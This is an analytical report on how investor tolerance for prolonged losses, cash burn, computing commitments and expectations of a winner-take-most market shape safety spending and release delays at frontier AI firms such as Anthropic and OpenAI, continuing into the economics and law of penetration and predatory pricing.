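# How investor tolerance for prolonged losses shapes safety spending at frontier AI firms

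## Losses, investor patience and safety spending: the terms and the question

Frontier AI firms build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose AI division is Google DeepMind. Training and running these systems takes enormous amounts of computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for much of it with money from investors rather than customers. Investors have kept funding the two companies through years of losses because they expect a much larger payoff later. Many of them also believe that one or two firms will end up with most of the profit in AI. In this report, "investor patience" means investors' willingness to keep funding losses while they wait for a return.

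The firms acknowledge that their products could do great harm. Anthropic raised the possibility of catastrophic or existential risks in its IPO filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). Guarding against such harm takes money and, more awkwardly, time. Do patient investors make a firm more able to spend that money and time, or less willing to? The answer depends a good deal on which kinds of losses, patience and safety spending are meant.

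### Operating loss, net loss and cash burn

An operating loss is the amount by which a firm's operating costs exceed its revenue, before financing items and changes in the value of securities. A net loss includes those items too. Cash burn is the cash a firm uses up in a period, regardless of the profit or loss it reports. The three figures would be close together at a corner shop, but at an AI firm they can differ by a factor of a hundred or have opposite signs.

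Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026 are the clearest example. The company published them in October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing US law requires before a public share sale. The net loss was $80.7 billion, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, ranked among the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. But $72.4 billion of it came from an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments.

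A convertible note is a loan that the lender can later exchange for shares. It can create an accounting loss that grows as the borrower's valuation rises. Suppose an investor lends a start-up $1 billion through a note that converts into shares now worth $1 billion. If the start-up's valuation triples, those shares are worth $3 billion, and its accountants book the $2 billion increase in what it owes as a loss, although no money has left the firm.

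The figures below run from revenue down to the cash left over. The operating figures come from Rijo's (2026) account of the filing, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and the cash figures come from Tully's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Operating loss | 0.69 |
| Rise in value of convertible notes and similar instruments | 72.4 |
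| Other items below the operating line | about 7.7 |
| Net loss | 80.7 |
| Cash received from operations | +3.93 |
| Capital spending (equipment and the like) | 0.48 |
| Cash left after capital spending | about +3.45 |

So Anthropic burned no cash in those six months; it took in more than it paid out.

Even an operating loss is a poor guide to cash. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented on short contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. The donation charges involved no cash, and operations brought in $2.64 billion of cash that quarter (Sirois, 2026, *Everyone Sees Anthropic’s $104B Loss*). Sirois owns the shares and is arguing for them, but the distinction between losses and cash is sound. The gap is wider over the company's whole life. By the end of September its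 accumulated losses were $156 billion. It had raised about $141 billion, by the count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and still had about $131 billion of it, which suggests that it has used about $10 billion of its investors' cash since its founding.

Cash burn can also be far larger than the reported loss, because a firm that buys its own chips pays for them at once, while its accountants spread the cost over several years. Anthropic's capital spending was so small because it has mostly rented its computing power. Tully reports that the company now plans to buy some of the equipment itself.

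The headline loss figure is almost useless for judging investor patience. Anthropic reported its largest losses in quarters when the holders of its notes were getting richer, so those losses didn't require patience from them. Investors need patience when they must cover operating losses with new cash.

### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending means the money, staff, computing power and time a firm uses to make its systems safe, including the revenue it forgoes by delaying or restricting a product.

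Research is general work on why models behave as they do and how to train them to behave well. Testing and security concern a particular model. Staff try to provoke dangerous behaviour before release, monitor for it afterwards, and protect the model's files from theft.

Staff and computing power overlap with both of these, so adding them would count the same dollars twice. They need separate attention because their price understates what the firm gives up. When chips are scarce, a cluster running safety experiments is unavailable to train the next model or serve customers. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-contract computing, which cost far more than the same capacity on a long contract, gives some idea of how scarce chips were in 2026. An outsider may therefore learn more from a safety team's share of the chips than from its share of the payroll.

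The remaining part of safety spending is costly delay, which means postponing the training or release of a model for safety reasons and losing revenue or competitive position as a result. It seldom appears in a budget, mainly because accountants record transactions, and a sale that never took place does not produce one.

Anthropic's third quarter shows how much revenue a firm could lose by delaying a model, a loss its accounts would not record. Revenue ran at about $5.7 billion a month. EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026) includes an estimate from the data firm PitchBook that models less than six months old earned 80% of this, or roughly $4.5 billion a month. Delaying a new model by a month would cost much less than that, since most customers would keep paying for the old one. But if, purely for illustration, a quarter of the $4.5 billion went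 to a rival, the delay would cost over $1.1 billion.

Some safety costs appear in the accounts under other headings. Tully found that about 70% of Anthropic's large computing contracts, by value, are non-cancellable, so the company pays whether or not it uses the capacity. If it paused a training run for safety reasons, it would still owe that money, and its accountants would record it as computing costs, as they do in any other month.

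Outsiders also cannot easily tell why a firm held a model back. Tests may have turned up something alarming, the firm may have too few chips to serve demand, or a competitor may have just released something better. Often several of these are true at once. Outsiders see only the release date, and the firm has every reason to describe a late release as a careful one. Putting a figure on costly delay means estimating both when the model would otherwise have appeared and why it did not, and no auditor verifies either estimate. Still, there is little doubt that the cost is real. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in its S-1 that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, EconoTimes reported.

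### Slack or race

There are two opposed views of how patient money affects all this.

On the first view, patience creates slack, meaning resources beyond what the firm needs to get through the year. Managers with several years' cash, unlike those who must find next month's wages, can pay for research that will earn nothing soon and can hold a model back for three months. Patient investors are therefore good for safety, which is at risk when they lose patience.

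On the second view, patient investors fund a race. They cover billions of dollars of losses only for a chance at a dominant position, and they expect the firm to get there first. The firm spends the money on chips and engineers, its rivals raise more to keep up, and everyone comes to see a safety delay as lost ground. More patience then makes the race longer and better funded, and safety is crowded out.

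| | When money is plentiful | When money is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | Safety spending rises and firms accept more costly delay | Firms cut safety work early, because it earns little soon, and can no longer afford delay |
| Race | Safety budgets may grow in dollars, but their share of spending falls and delays get shorter | If the whole industry is short, the race slows and the pressure to hurry eases; if one firm is short, it hurries to impress investors and cuts safety |

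Some cells of the table are more useful as tests than others. Both views imply less safety when a single firm runs short of money, so a struggling company that dismisses its safety team doesn't help us choose between them. The informative cases are a boom and a shortage that hits every firm together. Even in a boom, a growing safety budget fits either view, since everything else is growing too. The share of spending that goes to safety is better evidence, and whether firms become more willing to delay is better still, but delay is the part of safety spending with the worst records.

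Each of the two views could be right about a different part of safety spending. Investors might be happy for a firm to hire safety researchers, who cost little compared with chips and may improve the product, but still punish it for missing a release date. In that case, patient investors would fund research and testing but discourage delay.

Anthropic does not fit the slack view well. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that at the end of June 2026 it held more cash than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. If a firm needed only cash to slow down, Anthropic could have done so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a slower pace. In a September 2026 essay he argued that commercial competition can heighten AI risks, and called for more deliberate development while safeguards catch up. But Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as ruling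 out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. The company will accept evaluators working inside it, but the other measures must apply across the industry. On this reading, Anthropic doesn't slow down because of its rivals, and money has little to do with it.

A prospectus is imperfect evidence, because lawyers write it for people deciding whether to buy shares. Mowshowitz himself thinks the company played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. Still, a company that plays this down to investors presumably has some idea of what they want to hear.

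### Patience about profit and patience about progress

Much of the disagreement between the slack view and the race view comes from treating patience about profit and patience about progress as the same thing. An investor may be content to wait ten years for a dividend but see a single month of falling behind competitors as a reason to sell. The slack view requires investors who are patient about both profit and progress, while the race view requires only patience about profit. Whether the people who finance AI firms are patient about progress as well as profit is an empirical question.

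A small piece of evidence comes from October 2026, when Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its revenue had grown by 45% in one quarter. AsiaOne's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $102b in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that some of them were disappointed because revenue had more than doubled in the quarter before. Anthropic had also made operating losses in 2025 and the first half of 2026, but their disappointment was about the slower growth.

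Revenue growth and progress in capability are distinct but closely related here. Mowshowitz connects the weaker quarter with a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of its rivals, though he also mentions claims that demand dips at that time of year. If recent models do bring in four-fifths of revenue, an investor who watches growth is also indirectly watching the release schedule. Investors' patience about profit has limits as well. AsiaOne describes them looking harder at whether the vast sums going into chips and data centres will ever earn a sufficient return.

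### Three ways of paying for frontier AI

Investors can press on a firm in different ways depending on how it gets its money, and the leading firms fall into three types.

OpenAI relies on outside investors to cover large losses. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13.07 billion, an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. These figures became public through the press, since OpenAI had not filed accounts as Anthropic has. A company with losses this large has to keep raising money from investors, who can ask each time what it has achieved since the last round.

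Anthropic is a newly listed firm near break-even. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, before returning to a loss in the third. Its listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It has little immediate need for new money, but its shareholders can now sell on any trading day at a publicly visible price. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

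Google DeepMind is a division of a profitable parent and has no investors of its own to court. Google's senior managers decide how much of the profit from advertising and other businesses goes to AI. This looks like the purest case of slack, if those managers are patient about progress. Even financially, though, it is not quite pure, because the parent's profits no longer cover everything. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted Google's plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

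The three firms differ in much besides their financing, and they have ties to one another. Google, for instance, sells Anthropic much of the computing power it uses. Any difference between their safety records could therefore have many explanations. Comparing Anthropic with itself over time may be cleaner, because its finances have changed. In 2025 it had an operating loss of about $8.1 billion on $4.6 billion of revenue, so it spent roughly $2.80 for every dollar it earned, compared with about $2.60 at OpenAI. A year later Anthropic was close to covering its costs, with the same founders and stated mission. If financing matters as much as either view supposes, Anthropic's conduct on safety should have changed too.

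## Why investors fund years of losses at frontier AI firms

At the end of 2026, OpenAI still needed investors to cover large operating losses, while Anthropic did not. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The adjusted figure excludes the shares OpenAI gives employees as pay. Those cost another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of documents seen by The Wall Street Journal. With them, the loss was about $13.5 billion.

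Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Excluding stock pay and the donation charges, it made a profit of 15% of revenue (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The table gives both companies' adjusted results, with Anthropic's calculated from its published margins.

| $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
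| Revenue, third quarter | about 10 | 17.0 |
| Adjusted operating result, second quarter | −10.1 | about +2.2 |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | −10.9 | about +2.5 |
| Latest fundraising | seeking 20 | raised 107 |
| Valuation at that fundraising | 1,250 | about 1,500 |

The reported figures somewhat overstate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. Dina notes that Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. An accounting difference of this kind could not explain a gap of $13 billion a quarter in operating results.

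Anthropic raised $107 billion in November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and placed another $26 billion privately. OpenAI was still raising money that month, with a reported target of $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026).

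At that valuation, $20 billion buys about 1.6% of OpenAI. A full year of losses at the third-quarter rate would come to about $44 billion, and existing owners would give up about 3.5% of the company to raise that much. Investors tolerate the losses in large part because, as long as the valuation holds, covering them takes only a small share of the company. If the valuation halved, covering the same losses would take twice as large a share.

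The valuation depends on what investors expect, and OpenAI has already disappointed them once. In October it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

Parent companies fund Google's AI division and xAI, which makes the Grok models. Google's division also benefits from chips that Google designs itself, a cloud business that runs its models, and a search engine and phones that bring them to users.

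xAI belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which raised about $75 billion when it listed in June. SpaceX's AI business had third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion and capital spending of $16.44 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). A good deal of that revenue comes from renting computing power to other AI firms. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. If it paid the full rate throughout the third quarter, it supplied about half of the revenue of a competitor's AI business.

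### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Some of the most patient investors in AI firms also sell them computing power. Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion to three cloud companies: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Google reportedly owns about 14% of Anthropic, and Amazon has invested billions, according to The State of AI, an industry newsletter. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier and one of its main shareholders. Close to half of OpenAI's 2025 spending went to Microsoft, Cape Fear Advisors found.

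An AI firm's supplier can afford to pay more for the firm's shares than other investors can. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI firm, and the firm spends all of it on the cloud company's computing. If that computing costs $6 billion to provide, the cloud company has in effect paid $6 billion for $10 billion of shares. It earns the $4 billion margin whether or not the AI firm ever makes a profit.

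Suppliers have good reason to wait for an AI firm to become profitable, but less reason to accept slower progress. While a supplier still collects what existing contracts guarantee during a safety delay, the firm needs fewer new chips, so it is less likely to sign the larger contract the supplier hopes for next.

These companies also can't rely on one another for money indefinitely. In October, according to EconoTimes, the analyst Craig Moffett argued that SpaceX's AI expansion needs customers from outside the technology sector. If those customers don't appear, a supplier that has invested in its largest buyer could lose both the investment and the buyer at once.

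### What a chance of winning is worth

Investors who fund a loss-making AI firm are buying a chance at a very large profit some years away. A simple formula gives the value of that chance today:

value = p × W / (1 + r)^T

Here p is the chance that the firm wins, W is what the winning position will be worth, T is the number of years until then, and r is the yearly return the investor requires.

Suppose W is $5 trillion, which is about what Apple, the most valuable listed company, was worth in November 2026. Let T be 8 years and r be 15%. Money that grows by 15% a year roughly triples in eight years, since 1.15^8 is about 3.06. W is therefore worth about $1.63 trillion today, and each percentage point of p is worth about $16 billion.

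Suppose the firm holds back a model for three months for safety reasons, a rival gets ahead, and the firm's chance of winning falls from 30% to 28%. That drop costs its investors about $33 billion in expected value. A safety research budget of $500 million costs them only as much as a drop of 0.03 percentage points. Even an investor who thought the research was useless would hardly bother to argue about the budget, but would fight the delay.

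These inputs are guesses, but changing them does not close the gap.

| Prize | Required return | Years | Value of one point of p | Cost of losing two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | 15% | 8 | $16 billion | $33 billion |
| $5 trillion | 10% | 8 | $23 billion | $47 billion |
| $5 trillion | 25% | 8 | $8 billion | $17 billion |
| $5 trillion | 15% | 4 | $29 billion | $57 billion |
| $1 trillion | 15% | 8 | $3 billion | $7 billion |

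The second and third rows complicate the view that patient investors are good for safety. An investor who accepts a return of 10% a year is more patient than one who demands 25%, but loses almost three times as much from the same delay. This is because a more patient investor puts a higher value on a distant payoff, and therefore on each percentage point of the chance of getting it.

If every firm pauses together, no firm's chance of winning falls, but the prize arrives three months later. That delay costs investors 2.4% of the value of their stake if they require a 10% return, and 5.4% if they require 25%. If one firm delays alone and its chance of winning drops from 30% to 28%, its investors lose 6.7% of the value of their stake, whatever return they require. Patient investors should therefore mind a shared pause much less than a solitary one, while impatient investors should mind the two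 almost equally. This fits Anthropic's position that measures to slow down must apply across the industry.

The two-point figure is the least supported number in the calculation, because nobody has measured how much a three-month delay reduces a firm's chance of winning. The reduction surely depends on the firm's position. A firm with a long lead might lose nothing, and one far behind has little chance of winning anyway. The reduction would be largest in a close race, which is also where a firm is most likely to face the choice.

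If no single firm wins the market, a three-month delay costs far less. In the earlier illustration, a one-month delay sent about $1.1 billion of Anthropic's sales to a rival, so three months would send about $3.4 billion. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing. If half of the lost sales would have been profit, the delay costs $1.7 billion, about a twentieth of the $33 billion. If customers wait for the new model instead of leaving, Anthropic gets most of that profit three months late and loses only about $60 million in interest at 15% a year.

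In such a market, a $500 million research budget is no longer trivial compared with the cost of a delay, and managers could weigh one against the other. This comparison therefore depends heavily on whether AI is a winner-take-most market, or at least on whether investors believe it is.

### Will one or two firms take most of the profit?

Share prices are at least as consistent with investors expecting two or three very profitable firms as with their expecting only one. If only one firm could win a prize worth $1.63 trillion today, all the firms' chances of winning it would together be worth no more than $1.63 trillion. But Anthropic alone sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. For a single prize to justify both valuations, it would have to be worth more than $8 trillion in eight years, even if Google and SpaceX had no chance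 of winning it. Allowing for Anthropic's cash, or for investors who accept a lower return, lowers this figure but leaves it above $5 trillion.

The usual argument for concentration is that competing is expensive. In an opinion piece, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, the investing writer Pejic (2026) says that in frontier AI "cash often translates linearly to model quality", and concludes that Anthropic and Google will leave OpenAI behind because they can raise money more easily. The underlying point is sound, because a firm must pay to train a model whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the largest firm can spread that cost over the most customers. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers.

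Sales to businesses are already concentrated. Pejic cites an estimate that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on language model APIs, close to double its nearest rival's share, so the two firms together would have more than four-fifths of the market. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, and it misses much of Google's business because Google bundles AI into its office software and cloud services.

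User data and the difficulty of switching could entrench a leader further. A firm with more users sees more of the tasks people want done and more of its models' failures, and can use both in training. Its customers also build their software around its models, and their staff get used to them. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But businesses everywhere were buying much more AI during that time, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic's customers would find it hard to leave.

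A stronger argument, if it is right, is that AI will speed up AI research. A firm with the best model could use it to build the next one sooner, so a small lead would grow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" to describe the final stage, in which models design and train their own successors. Anthropic hasn't reached it, but its engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Code is only part of research, though, and more of it does not always mean better models. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, closing the loop is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

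In its November amendment, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration in progress due to AI. Rijo explains that meeting it would trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic would then face stricter safety requirements just when, by its own account, it could lose the business by falling behind.

It is less clear that faster research would produce a lasting winner. Suppose one firm automates its AI research and doubles its pace, and a rival three months behind does the same three months later. The leader is then ahead by twice as much research as before, but still by only three months. To make its lead permanent, it must either use those months to do something the rival can't undo, such as buying up scarce chips or signing customers to long contracts, or keep accelerating its research in a way the rival can't copy.

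The lead in revenue has changed hands quickly so far. In the third quarter of 2025 OpenAI's revenue was about two and a half times Anthropic's. By the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic was ahead, and by the third its revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's. This is hard to reconcile with a market in which the early leader's advantages compound. Anthropic's growth then slowed to match OpenAI's, at about 50% a quarter, so its relative lead stopped growing. Axios had warned in June that the lead "could be fleeting".

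However, a market can still end up with a dominant firm after its leader changes. Google entered web search late, after several other companies had led the market. AI firms may be competing for a dominant position that nobody has secured yet, in which case a few early changes of leader would be expected.

Customers' purchasing terms are better evidence against a lasting winner. Kahn found that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, its customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, or roughly two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company has been offering discounts for multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which it would have little reason to do if customers were already locked in. Many businesses also buy through cloud platforms that sell several firms' models, so they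 can send routine work to a cheap model and keep an expensive one for harder tasks.

Prices are falling as well. Nolan reports that price cuts and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. That was only about 3% of its revenue. Dina attributes part of OpenAI's recovery to "aggressive price cuts". Low prices now could help a firm dominate the market later, but it would eventually have to raise them, and open-weight models would make that harder. Developers of these models publish the model files, so any company with suitable computers can run them or sell access. This limits what a frontier firm can charge for work that doesn't need the best model.

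Anthropic appears to earn most of its revenue from recent models. Customers will evidently pay a lot for the newest model even when older or free ones are available, so a lead is valuable, but a company has to win it again every few months.

Even a firm that won nearly all the customers might not keep the profit. Its suppliers could raise their prices, and when computing power is scarce the firm would have little choice but to pay. W could then be much smaller than investors expect.

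On balance, AI looks like a market for a handful of very large firms whose ranking keeps changing. The case for a single lasting winner rests mostly on closing the loop, which no firm has yet done. But investors don't need to be convinced of that case to act as if it were true. If they see only a one-in-five chance of a single winner, a three-month delay still costs them about $8 billion on average by the figures above, nearly five times as much as in an ordinary market. Most of that average loss comes from the single-winner case, because so much more money is at stake in it.

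### How computing commitments turn a delay into a cash problem

So far, delays have lowered the value of firms' shares, which doesn't stop the firms from paying their bills. But if a firm has long computing contracts, a delay can leave it short of cash.

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from under $500 billion to over $900 billion, although they all appeared within about three weeks.

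| Date in 2026 | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | at least $475 billion | Cloud computing purchases (Kahn) |
| 26 October | up to $567 billion | Planned spending on computing (Forlini) |
| 26 October | up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases (Kahn) |
| 28 October | about $800 billion | Computing commitments (Mowshowitz) |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases (Rijo) |
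| 10 November | $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases (EconoTimes) |

Anthropic gave no overall total in its October filing, so journalists added up the contracts it described, but they didn't all count the same ones. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) reached a lower total than Kahn did on the same day. The two November figures are the company's own. New contracts account for some of the increase (the commitment to Google alone grew by $6.8 billion in a week), but most of it seems to come from counting more of what Anthropic had already signed.

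The dates of the payments matter more than the total. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $70.7 billion comes to $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion a month. If sales stopped growing, these payments would take all of the company's revenue, leaving none for salaries. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments, but in the same document it told investors to expect slower growth.

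A made-up firm shows why fixed payments matter. It takes in $10 billion a quarter and spends $8 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else, leaving $1 billion. A delayed model then cuts its revenue by 15%. If it paid for computing only as it used it, and used 15% less, it would still have $0.7 billion left. If it has to pay the full $8 billion under a fixed contract, it is $0.5 billion short and has to draw on its savings or ask investors for more money.

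In December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic has to arrange computing power years before it knows what its customers will want. He said it may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little and may be unable to pay if it orders too much, so the company plans for growth low enough that it expects to exceed it nine times out of ten. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that in early 2026 the company was still warning investors that profitable quarters might not last as computing payments came due.

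For now, Anthropic has ample funds to meet its commitments. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised another $107 billion in November. Together these would cover its commitments for more than two years with no revenue, if it had no other costs. Some of the contracts are also flexible. Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, Sean notes, and either side can leave the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice.

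The financial effect of a delay also depends on what the firm delays. If Anthropic holds back a finished model, it loses sales while its computing bill stays the same. If it pauses the training of a new model, it still owes that bill, but it can use some of the idle chips to serve customers and might do without some of its expensive short-term computing. A training pause could therefore leave Anthropic with more cash for the first few months but less later, when it had no new model to sell.

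A firm with OpenAI's losses has much less room for delay. It already spends more than twice what it earns, so any revenue it loses to a delay adds to what it must raise from investors. Borrowing to pay for chips makes a delay even harder to absorb. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that Anthropic's bankers were dividing among many lenders. Shareholders may accept a missed payment date for a better chance at $5 trillion, but lenders want to be paid on time because they get no share of that gain.

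## Selling below cost: penetration pricing and predatory pricing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cut some of their prices in 2026, even though OpenAI was still making large losses. A firm can have two reasons to sell at a loss. Penetration pricing means charging a low price early to gain customers, experience or scale that will make later sales profitable. Predatory pricing means charging a price that pays off only because it drives out or disciplines rivals and so allows higher prices later. Both leave little money from each sale for safety checks, but penetration pricing can end when the firm's costs fall, while predatory pricing can end only when its rivals give up.

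### Why an early loss can pay

Many firms' cost per unit falls as they gain experience making a product. Suppose a firm spends $10 to make each device in its first year, and its cost per device in the second year depends on how many it made in the first. In the second year, the market price is $10 and the firm sells 300 devices, regardless of what it charged in the first year.

| | Charges $12 in year one | Charges $8 in year one |
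|---|---|---|
| Devices sold in year one | 100 | 300 |
| Profit in year one | $200 | −$600 |
| Cost per device in year two | $9 | $5 |
| Profit in year two | $300 | $1,500 |
| Total | $500 | $900 |

The low price earns more in the end, even though no rival has left the market and no customer has paid more. The 200 extra sales reduce the second year's costs by $1,200, or $6 each. An extra device therefore costs the firm $10 now but saves it $6 later, so its real cost is $4. Michael Spence worked out this logic in *The Learning Curve and Competition* (1981). He found that a firm that values later profit as much as current profit should set today's price as if its costs had already fallen to their final level.

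Whether the lower price in the example is worthwhile depends on how patient investors are. Charging $8 instead of $12 costs the firm $800 in the first year and brings in an extra $1,200 in the second, which is worthwhile for any investor who requires a return of less than 50% a year.

Network effects can also justify an early loss. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in the 1980s that when a product, such as the telephone, becomes more useful as more people use it, its seller may benefit from charging the first users less than it costs to serve them. Paul Klemperer made a similar case for switching costs, the trouble and expense of changing supplier. Firms compete for new customers with low prices, then earn the money back by charging those customers more once leaving would be a nuisance.

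These reasons apply only weakly to AI. A chat assistant does not become much more useful when more people use it, and Kahn found that many of Anthropic's customers can leave at will. Experience probably matters more, because serving more customers gives engineers more chances to find savings and more examples of the model failing, though rivals can copy many of the savings.

### Does it pay to drive rivals out?

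*Discussion of Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov's The Economics of Predation* (Sweeting, 2012) defines predatory pricing as low prices that maximise a firm's value only because they make rivals more likely to leave the market. The economist John McGee argued in 1958 that such prices are seldom profitable. He had reviewed the court record of the case against Standard Oil, the American oil company that was then the textbook example of a predator, and found no evidence that it had used predatory pricing successfully.

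*Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) sets out his reasoning. A predator with three-quarters of the market sells three times as much as all its rivals together, so if their unit costs are equal, it also loses three times as much. The rivals can shut down for a while, leave it with all the losses, and come back when it raises its prices. Even if they never return, high prices will attract new firms. A company rich enough to win a price war could also have bought its rivals instead and begun collecting monopoly profits at once.

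Roland Koller gave this view some statistical support in 1971. He examined 26 American cases that plaintiffs had won and that had left a good trial record, and concluded that firms had attempted predation in seven and succeeded in four. Koller admitted that firms might avoid predation because it is illegal, in which case its rarity is weak evidence about whether it would be profitable. Christopher Leslie has since disputed McGee's history, citing later research that found Standard Oil did sell below cost.

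McGee treated each price war on its own. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, explained that a firm might fight a price war at a loss because other potential rivals are watching.

A hypothetical chain has a shop in each of 20 towns, where possible rivals decide one after another whether to open. The chain earns $10 million in a town it has to itself and $4 million in one it shares, and it loses $2 million in one where it starts a price war. Fighting therefore costs it $6 million more than sharing, and keeping one later rival away is worth $6 million, so the chain comes out ahead if a fight scares off two of them.

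If everyone knows these figures, however, the threat to fight isn't credible. In the twentieth town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market. Rivals know this, so a fight in the nineteenth town would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. The 1982 papers showed that a little doubt can make the threat credible again. If rivals think there is even a small chance that the chain's owner likes fighting, or has costs low enough to profit from it, an ordinary owner can fight early and be mistaken for that kind of owner. Rivals then stay away until only a few towns remain.

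Later economists described other ways predation can work. A predator can pretend its low price comes from a cheaper production method, so that rivals think they have lost fairly, or it can frighten a rival's lenders. Most economists now accept that predation can be rational, but they disagree about how often firms try it.

### The legal tests

Judges need a rule they can apply to a company's accounts. In 1975 the law professors Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed that courts treat any price at or above average variable cost as lawful and any price below it as unlawful. Average variable cost is the part of a firm's costs that rises with output, divided by the number of units. A firm that sells below average variable cost would lose less by not making the sale, so it must have some other reason to sell.

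That reason may be innocent, as with the device maker above, which harmed nobody but would fail the test if its $10 was all variable cost. But in practice the rule mostly helped defendants. Wansley and Weinstein report that plaintiffs' success rate had been as high as 78% before the proposal and was 8% in the seven years after it.

The US Supreme Court set the present standard for predatory pricing claims in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993). One cigarette maker had accused another of selling generic cigarettes at a loss to force the accuser to raise its own prices. The court ruled that a plaintiff must prove that the defendant's price was below "an appropriate measure" of its costs and that the defendant had a reasonable prospect of recoupment. Recoupment means earning back the losses from low prices after rivals have left the market or given in. The court reasoned that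 without recoupment, customers get cheaper goods.

To show that recoupment is likely, a plaintiff must explain why rivals will leave or stop competing on price, and why new firms won't replace them. Wansley and Weinstein want courts to drop the recoupment requirement. They call the standard "nearly impossible" to satisfy, although some plaintiffs have won settlements. *A Sheep in Wolf's Clothing* argues against loosening the rules because platforms often have good competitive reasons for low prices, and even the present law may deter some of this pricing. *Predatory Pricing* (2018) objects to the requirement that prices be below cost, arguing that prices above cost are probably the greater danger in monopoly cases. A dominant firm with low costs could undercut a newcomer without making a loss.

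### Why the two are hard to tell apart

A price can be an investment and an attack at the same time. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014), in *The Economics of Predation*, modelled two firms whose costs fall with experience. In each period they set their prices and then decide whether to stay in the market. Put simply, each firm looks for the price that maximises

profit today + (chance of winning the sale × value of its own extra experience) − (chance the rival wins it × harm from the rival's extra experience)

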